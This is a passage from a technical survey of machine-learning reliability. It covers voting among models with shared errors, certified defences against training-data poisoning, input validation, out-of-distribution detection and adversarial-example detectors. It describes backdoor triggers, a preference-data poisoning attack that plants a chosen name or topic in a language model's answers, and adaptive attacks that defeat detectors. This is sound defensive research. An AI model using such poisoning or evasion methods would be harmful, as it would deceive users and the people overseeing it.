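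Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through the points has a radius of 13.

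Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that they averaged 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this improvement came from outvoting the one very poor program, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

Choosing one of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed would have worked better than voting. About 68% of the groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The researchers knew which programs were good because they had a reference program with the right answers. A developer without one could run the versions side by side before release and investigate every disagreement. That would probably have exposed the circle mistake, which a person could then fix.

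In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of voting across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

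### Shared mistakes in language models

A vote can still pick the right answer when many models are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. If two of five models are right and the other three each give a different wrong answer, the right answer has the most votes. It loses if those three give the same wrong answer.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. We would expect some of this agreement, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But more accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even when they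 came from different companies. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models have similar internal representations, which other researchers have found across models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

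The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten percentage points above the average model, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Voting is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Someone who has a set of questions with known answers can find the best model, which scores higher than the vote. Flawed questions also caused some of the shared failures. Of the ten hardest questions, two relied on a document that the models had not received, and one contained contradictory figures.

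### How many votes a panel is worth

One way to measure the loss from shared errors is to ask how many independent voters would be as informative. Count each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, and average over N voters. If the voters are independent, the variance of this average is the variance for one voter divided by N. If every pair of voters has a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The effective number of voters is therefore

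N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would be worth three independent votes.

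The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. In two related tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people disagreed on many items, so some of the errors may be differences of opinion.

The effective number depends only on how pairs of voters overlap, so it can be misleading. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each model gets ten wrong, and each pair shares five mistakes. If all three models are wrong on the same five questions, the vote gets five wrong. If each pair shares a different five, all three models are never wrong on the same question, but the vote gets 15 wrong, which is worse than any single model. The correlation between each pair is 0.44 in both cases.

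Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model got wrong. No method that selects one of the models' answers can get those right. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so the highest score such a method could reach is 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models predicted that all the models would fail together on only about 2% of the problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%.

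Question format affects this ceiling. Chen removed the answer options from 79 graduate-level science questions that at least one model had answered correctly in multiple-choice form. For ten of these questions, no model then gave the right answer. When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one is likely to be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can overstate how well a combined system could do.

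### Diversity against accuracy

When choosing models for a vote, designers sometimes have to decide between a more accurate model and one that differs more from the others. Chen tested all 455 three-model combinations of 15 models. On a hard benchmark, the vote scored on average ten percentage points below its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three attempts by the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

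Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this trade-off. If two models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both err is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the experiments, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. By the formula, if two models each err 10% of the time, this would reduce how often both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering each model's error rate to 8% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would have the same effect.

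The measured benefit was smaller still. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read the models' judgements of true and false statements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method, but increased it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

Pairing a network with a different but less accurate one can add many disagreements while barely reducing shared mistakes. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested pairs of networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and accepted an answer only if both networks agreed. Two similar networks made 42 and 49 errors, and they agreed on the same wrong digit 21 times. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same image only about 0.2 times. Replacing the network that made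 49 errors with one of a different design that made 160 reduced the shared mistakes only to 19 and raised the number of disagreements from 46 to 158. A system has to handle each disagreement in some other way.

### Choosing the voting rule

A camera image can contain many objects, so detectors have to vote on each one separately. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, studied groups of two and three detectors in a driving simulator, varying the models and the cameras. In their example image of a person, a bicycle and a dog, both detectors find the person and one finds the bicycle, but neither finds the dog, so no voting rule can recover it. A rule that accepts any detection finds the person and the bicycle, while a rule that requires agreement finds only the person.

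The averages of these two shares over many images give an upper and a lower limit on how reliable any voting rule can be with those detectors. If the limits are far apart, the choice of rule matters a lot. A rule that accepts a detection from any one detector makes the car less likely to miss a pedestrian, but it also accepts every false alarm, so the car brakes unnecessarily more often.

Voting can also account for how bad each mistake would be. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, gave more weight to models whose mistakes carried less risk. Reading a 20 km/h limit as 70 counts as much worse than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing. Their rule also adds up the models' confidence in each possible sign, so it can reach a decision when three models name three different signs. They report that it reduced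 severe mistakes.

With language models, a system can compare the written reasoning as well as the answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the steps where the models' reasoning diverges and have another model judge which path has better support. With small models of 3 to 8 billion weights, this method beat majority voting by about three percentage points on average. On school maths problems where the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time. The judge may make the same mistakes as the voters, because it is also a language model.

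### Why one attack can fool several models

An adversarial input made to fool one model often fools others, even ones the attacker has never had access to. A major reason is that models trained for the same task tend to rely on many of the same patterns.

A simplified example shows why partial similarity is enough. Suppose a model scores how much an image looks like a stop sign by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, which is 1% of the brightness range, in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.01.

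If another model's weights have the same sign as the original's for 75% of the pixels, 7,500 of the changes lower its score for the altered image and 2,500 raise it, so the score falls by 0.5. That is half the effect on the original model, but about 50 times the effect of random changes. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like this for small changes to an image.

Gao and colleagues tested their traffic-sign vote against two standard attacks that use this principle, and report that three networks of different designs voting together resisted them better than single networks did. An attacker who knows about the vote can design an adaptive attack, for example by choosing changes that lower the combined score of all three networks. Resistance to an image made against one network is therefore weak evidence that the vote would withstand an adaptive attack.

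### A vote that doesn't need independence

Attackers can also poison the training data by adding, removing or altering examples. A vote can provide a guarantee against this without assuming that the models' errors are independent. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes the answer with the most votes. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote.

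Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After r poisoned examples, the winner has at least n₁ − r votes and the runner-up has at most n₂ + r. The winner stays ahead if n₁ − r > n₂ + r, which means

r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2.

For example, 50 models classify a traffic sign, and 34 vote for "stop", 12 for "yield" and four for other signs. Half the lead is 11, so an attacker cannot change the answer by adding or removing up to ten examples. Even if ten models switched from "stop" to "yield", "stop" would win by 24 votes to 22. With 11 poisoned examples there could be a tie, and the result would depend on the tie-breaking rule. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, because the new version may belong to a different part, so the guarantee covers five altered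 examples.

For this to work, the way an example is assigned to a part must depend only on the example itself. Levine and Feizi add up each image's pixel values, divide by the number of models and use the remainder to choose the part. If they assigned images to the parts in order instead, an attacker could insert one image at the front, which would shift all the others and change every model's training data. Training must also be repeatable, meaning the same data always produces the same model.

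The guarantee covers only the effect of the poison, not blind spots that all the models learn from the clean data. Each model also learns from much less data, which lowers accuracy:

| Images | Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed examples that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
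| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Everyday objects | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Dividing the data among more models raises the highest possible guarantee, but only if the models stay accurate enough to agree. With everyday objects and traffic signs, the larger number of models lowered both accuracy and the guarantee. The protection is also small compared with the training set, since nine examples are less than 0.02% of the 50,000 images of everyday objects.

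The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89.0% accurate on images of everyday objects, and its result for half the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

Later work has improved the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller pieces and uses more models, giving each piece to several of them. Levine and Feizi's basic calculation assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates the worst case for false labels from the networks' internal details.

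According to the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the models need as few examples as possible to learn the task.

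The guarantee is less complete against backdoors, in which poisoned examples teach a model to respond to a trigger such as a sticker on a sign. It ensures that the vote on a sign with the sticker is the same as if the training data were clean. But *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this helps only if the trigger doesn't also fool models trained on clean data, as a sticker that hides most of the sign might.

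The same method can protect a language model if the models vote on each word or word fragment. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, the examples that teach a model which answers people prefer, to plant a chosen name or topic in the model's answers. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote among 20 models. That much poison would probably reach all 20 parts of the data, far beyond what the guarantee covers, so the result shows only how the vote performed against this particular attack. The vote also requires running 20 models for every piece of text, which few edge devices could do.

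## Checking inputs for errors and unfamiliar cases

Adding models to a vote doesn't help when every model receives the same bad input. Input validation checks whether the model can be trusted with an input, not whether its answer is right. For a pedestrian detector built for daylight, a good input check rejects a night image even if the detector would find the person in it, and accepts a noon image even if the detector would miss the person.

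### From format to neighbouring sensors

The checks that take the least computation need only the latest reading and a few earlier ones. For example, a buoy might report the sea temperature once an hour to a model that predicts algae blooms. IOOS (2020), a manual from the US Integrated Ocean Observing System, lists 13 checks for such sensors. The table shows the results of seven of them, using the manual's example limits, for a sensor stuck at 15 °C in spring and for one that still tracks changes in water temperature but drifts by 0.02 °C a day.

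| Check | Example limit | Stuck sensor | Drifting sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Message has 128 characters | Passes | Passes |
| Physical range | −2.5 to 40 °C | Passes | Passes |
| Season | 12 to 18 °C in spring | Passes until the season changes | Passes until the error is large |
| Spike | Within 3 °C of the average of the readings before and after | Passes | Passes |
| Rate of change | At most three standard deviations of the past 25 hours | Passes | Passes |
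| Flat line | Five readings within 0.05 °C are a failure | Fails at the fifth reading | Passes |
| Low variation | Less than 0.1 °C of movement in 12 hours is a failure | Fails | Passes |

The flat-line check catches the stuck sensor within hours, but its limit has to suit the site. If the readings came every five minutes, five of them would span only 20 minutes, and calm water can stay within 0.05 °C for that long. The drifting sensor is wrong by 2 °C after 100 days, but according to IOOS, automated real-time checks most likely can't detect this kind of error, so someone has to recalibrate the sensor or compare it with another one.

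Readings in the wrong units can also pass the range check. If a buoy reports in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, it sends 59 for water at 15 °C, which fails the check. But it sends 39.2 for water at 4 °C, which is just inside the range, so only the seasonal check would flag it.

A second sensor can help catch a stuck one, but the method of comparison matters. The manual's rule flags a sensor if its reading jumps while its neighbour's does not. This rule can't flag a stuck sensor, because its reading never changes. When a cold current arrives, the healthy sensor's reading drops while the stuck one stays at 15 °C, so the rule flags the healthy sensor. Comparing the temperatures themselves works better, though with only two sensors the operator still can't tell which is wrong. The sensors also have to be close together, because the water a few hundred metres away can be very different.

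Agreement between sensors is weak evidence that they are right if the same fault could affect them all. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The French accident investigator BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* describes how two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing, stopped moving in level flight and never moved again. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and that water got into at least two of the three and later froze. If two sensors freeze at similar angles, a system that follows the majority will reject the third even if it still works. A check for readings that stop changing might not have helped at first either, because the true angle hardly changes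 in steady level flight.

### Automated validation at Google

An engineer can write the limits for one buoy by hand, but a large commercial model may use thousands of data fields produced by many programs. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that hundreds of Google's product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day.

The system compares data with a schema, a written description of what each field should contain. The schema can specify whether a field holds text or numbers, what share of examples must include it, how many values it may have and which values are allowed. It can also limit how far the mix of values shifts between training data and live data, or from one batch to the next. For example, if 30% of the training examples came from phones and 45% of the live ones do, a limit of ten percentage points would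 trigger an alarm.

One team at Google used a data validation system on a model that helped collect customer feedback in apps. The system found values in the live data that never occurred in the training data. The program that prepared the live data wrote a text field entirely in lower case, while the training program kept capitals inside the words, so the model treated the same text as different values. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model improved measurably. Another team was moving to a new platform when the system reported that many training examples lacked some fields, which helped the team find a bug in the program that generated them. Errors like these rarely cause a crash, because a model can still train on incomplete or inconsistent data.

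Some tools also analyse a dataset and suggest rules for it, such as Amazon's Deequ, described in *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*. A person should review the suggestions, because rules derived from faulty data will accept the same fault later. Checks on whole batches can also miss a single bad source, since one stuck buoy among 10,000 barely changes the distribution of temperatures.

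### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A photograph can satisfy every rule in a schema and still show something absent from the model's training data. Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to catch such inputs by scoring every input and rejecting those on the wrong side of a threshold.

The simplest score is the model's confidence. A classifier produces a number for each class, and softmax turns these numbers into proportions, the largest of which is the confidence. If the numbers for cat, dog and horse are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.94. If they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, it is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector accepts the first image and rejects the second.

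Another common score measures how far the input lies from the training data in the model's internal features, the numbers that its later layers compute. It usually uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here z is the list of features for the input, μ is the average list for one class, and Σ records how the features vary, separately and together, in the training data. The detector computes d² for every class and keeps the smallest. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that differs from the average only in the first feature, by 3, has d² = 3²/1² = 9. An input that differs only in the second, by 10, has d² = 10²/10² = 1, so it is less unusual even though it is further from the average.

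Designers often set a detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Image benchmarks report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, and call it the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, uses the same name for nearly the opposite measure. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of abnormal inputs and reports the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm. Lower is better on both measures, and a detector no better than chance scores about 95%.

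The area under the curve summarises the detector's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly, which gives an area of 0.83.

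### How well detectors work

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on classifiers trained to recognise the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard image collection. For their most accurate classifier, the best result on each set of unfamiliar images varied enormously:

| Unfamiliar images | Share accepted when 95% of familiar images pass | Area under the curve |
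|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO (checked to exclude familiar objects) | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The last set consists of 655 ImageNet images that are unusually hard because people had already mislabelled them. In one, a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, was labelled as an electric ray. The last two rows also show that the area alone can mislead, since Fi-ImageNet-1k has the slightly better area, yet far more of its images get past the detector at the chosen threshold.

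Even these figures slightly overstate how well detectors work, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results. Different detectors did best on different sets, and a designer has to choose one before knowing what inputs the system will receive. On the other hand, some of the older sets contain images of familiar objects, which a detector is right to accept.

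Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the scores used to detect unfamiliar inputs measure the wrong thing. Low confidence means that the model doesn't clearly favour one of its labels, which also happens with a familiar photo that contains both a cat and a dog. A classifier needs only features that separate its own classes, and those features may not distinguish an unfamiliar object from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.537.

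Adding an "anything else" class helps only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. In one experiment, a network trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the porcupines it was trained to recognise.

They also trained a linear classifier on labelled features to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On one difficult set, its area under the curve stayed more than 0.05 short of perfect, even with features from a very large model. The paper calls this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a more flexible classifier might do better with the same features.

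Experiments by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that the features of models that match images to text contain much of the information needed to detect unfamiliar objects. Given only the names of the familiar classes, one such model accepted 71.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. Adding the names of about 20 lookalikes for each class, suggested by a language model, reduced this to 51.3%. Adding the correct names of the unfamiliar objects reduced it to 6.0%, but a designer rarely has a list of those names.

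### Why detection is not always learnable

More training data can't always make up for not knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Suppose a detector learns only from familiar readings, which lie between 0 and 10. In one case, all the unfamiliar readings are above 10, so the detector should accept everything below that. In another, they are all between 4 and 6 and greatly outnumber the familiar readings there, so the detector should reject that range. The training data are the same in both cases, so any given method will produce the same detector for both, and that detector will do badly in at least one.

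Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems about learning to detect unfamiliar inputs, but find that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learning so that the amount of data required can differ from case to case, and several of the negative results become positive. A guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs that the familiar data can't confirm.

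### Why most alarms are false

A detector with good benchmark results can still produce mostly false alarms, because bad inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is bad, and the detector catches 95% of the bad inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are bad, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 good inputs, so only 1.9% of its 50,900 alarms are real.

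In general, if a share p of inputs is bad, and the detector flags a share s of the bad inputs and f of the good ones, the share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%. Catching every bad input would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.9% to 2.0%. The usual image benchmarks fix f at 5%, so at this base rate about 98% of alarms would be false even with the excellent result on plants.

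The detector is still useful because only about one in 19,000 of the inputs it accepts is bad, compared with one in 1,000 without it. Whether that is worth 50,000 false alarms depends on how disruptive each one is. A website can send a flagged photo to a person for review, but a car with a camera running at 30 frames a second would get a false alarm about every two-thirds of a second.

The car could wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, only 0.0125% of good frames would complete a run of three. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so an odd but harmless billboard may set off all three alarms. As with models that share mistakes, repeated alarms therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

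### Familiar but wrong, unfamiliar but right

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors on familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a detector by using the known labels. Across 18 tests with images of new kinds of object, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors.

In ordinary use the share could be far smaller, because unfamiliar inputs would be much rarer than in these tests. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on familiar images, and one image in 1,000 shows an object it can't name. In a million images it makes 49,950 errors on familiar images and 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only about 2% of all errors. It could also miss an image altered by an attacker, which may look familiar.

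A detector can also reject unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs until the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The researchers therefore recommend judging detectors by how many of the model's errors they catch.

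In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used three checks to monitor a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One compared the aircraft's position and angle with the conditions for which the system was designed. Another looked for unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges in the image. The third compared the network's internal values with those from training images that it had got right.

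| Checks used | Wrong answers rejected (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 |

The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, and the three checks together caught about half of these errors. But they also rejected so many correct answers that the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted images. Only the check on internal values did much better than rejecting images at random. The network was wrong on about 38% of the images rejected by that check, compared with 22% for each of the other two.

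The ranking reversed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With mild random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of them, and the check on internal values caught only about an eighth of these errors. The check on image properties caught all of the errors, but only by rejecting nearly every image, including most of those the network got right. That may be acceptable if noise is rare and the system has a good fallback for rejected images.

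### What the checks cost on a small device

Range, spike and flat-line checks need only a few comparisons and little memory. Five four-byte readings take up 20 bytes, and 12 hours of readings at five-minute intervals take up 576 bytes. Running these checks first also saves the device from running the model on malformed readings. In *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026), one model took 3.8 seconds per input on a small Arduino board.

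The same model used 254 of the board's 256 kilobytes of working memory, which leaves almost no room for a detector. The confidence score still fits because the model already computes it. Computing the Mahalanobis distance requires the matrix Σ⁻¹. With 64 features, the matrix has 4,096 entries and takes 16 kilobytes, which the device can keep in permanent storage because the values never change. With 1,024 features, it takes about four megabytes, more than the board's one megabyte of storage. Another method uses less memory by storing only the lowest and highest normal value of each feature for each class. This takes five kilobytes for 64 features and ten classes, but it misses unusual combinations of individually normal values.

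Some detectors also add computation. *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) notes that the original Mahalanobis detector and ODIN, another popular detector, send a signal backwards through the network for every input, as in training. This takes extra time and memory that a microcontroller may not have. *TCUQ* (2025) describes a method for microcontrollers that runs the model once per input and checks how consistent its outputs are over time. This method suits a continuous stream of sound or sensor readings better than a series of unrelated photographs, whose correct labels may change from one to the next.

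## Checking inputs when someone is trying to deceive the system

The detection rates in the previous section are averages over inputs that nobody designed to fool the detector. If a detector catches 95% of altered images, an attacker can look for one of the other 5%, and 14 independent tries give a better than even chance of finding one (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51). Someone with a copy of the detector can do far better than guess, because the calculation used to train a network can also be used to find how to change each pixel to lower the detector's score. Security depends on how the detector performs on the worst input an attacker can find, and a test with a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure that.

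### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a detector that needs no changes to the network it protects. The detector runs the network on the original image and on a simplified copy with fewer shades of each colour or with neighbouring pixels smoothed together. If the two predictions differ too much, the detector rejects the image.

Simplifying an image removes many of the small changes that attacks rely on. With eight shades, for example, each brightness value becomes the nearest multiple of 1/7. An attacker who raises a pixel from 0.60 to 0.61 does not change the simplified copy, because both values round to 0.57.

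The system compares the predictions by adding up the absolute differences between the proportions for each class. Suppose the network gives an altered stop sign 0.05 for "stop", 0.90 for "yield" and 0.05 for everything else, and gives the simplified copy 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The differences add up to 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.6, so a system with a threshold of 1 rejects the image.

In tests with eleven known attacks, the detector caught 98% of altered handwritten digits and 85% of altered colour photographs, with about 5% false alarms. None of these attacks took the detector into account, and Xu and colleagues warned that they couldn't guarantee it would stop an adaptive attack designed to evade it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) soon showed that feature squeezing was ineffective against an adaptive attack, and *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed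 that the version combining several simplifications could also be defeated.

### Ten detectors under adaptive attack

Like feature squeezing, other detectors have proved weak. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. Some attackers didn't know that a detector existed. Others knew only the type of detector and how it had been trained, so they practised on a copy they had trained themselves, since attacks often transfer between models. The rest knew everything about the detector, including its weights.

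Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against fully informed attackers, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector caught 98.5% of the digits altered by an attacker who did not know about it. A fully informed attacker fooled it every time, with changes that were on average only 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. On colour photographs, the same type of detector had to reject 40% of normal images to catch 70% of the images altered by an unaware attacker.

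### Why strong detection claims deserve suspicion

The failure of ten detectors doesn't prove that the next one will fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt that it will work. A detector is robust at distance 10 for a photo if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. A robust classifier has a harder task because it must label every altered version correctly, without the option to reject.

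Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that is robust at half the distance. Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a stop sign by a distance of at most 5. The classifier runs the detector on the altered photo and, if the detector returns a label, uses that label. The label must be "stop", because the altered photo is within 10 of the original.

If the detector rejects the altered photo, the classifier searches all images within 5 of it for one that the detector accepts. The original photo is one such image. Any image the search finds is at most 5 + 5 = 10 from the original, so the detector must label it "stop" too.

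The seven-bit memory code described earlier has the same property. It can detect any two flipped bits if the memory doesn't also use it to correct errors, but it can correct only one.

The search would have to cover far too many images for anyone to use this classifier in practice, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector supposedly handled 75% of small photos correctly at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known one achieved 30%.

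Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or their detectors were weaker than they claimed. Tramèr thinks the second explanation is more likely, since most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors. The theorem alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because unlimited computation might make robust classification easier. Tramèr argues that the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of training data, which extra computation when the classifier is used wouldn't fix.

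Detectors can still be useful despite the theorem. A detector may stop attackers who know nothing about it, and the option to reject inputs can double the distance a system withstands. The proof also doesn't cover stickers on road signs, because sticker size isn't the kind of distance it requires.

Claims about new detectors should be checked against today's classifiers, which have improved. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, is now 74%. Training the classifier that achieved this took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ operations. Its developers predicted that approaching the ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

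### Defences with a proof

A certified defence provides a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the network's answer to a particular input. The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A certified answer can still be wrong. For example, a network might mistake a stop sign for a yield sign and give the same wrong answer under every change the proof covers. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified.

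The size of a change is often measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The earlier stop sign attack, which changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, has a distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an attacker limited to a distance of 1 can change them all by only about 0.26% of the brightness range. A certificate for that distance covers subtle changes to the whole image, but not a sticker.

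Randomized smoothing obtains certificates by adding random noise to many copies of the image and taking the network's most common answer. The certified distance is

σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

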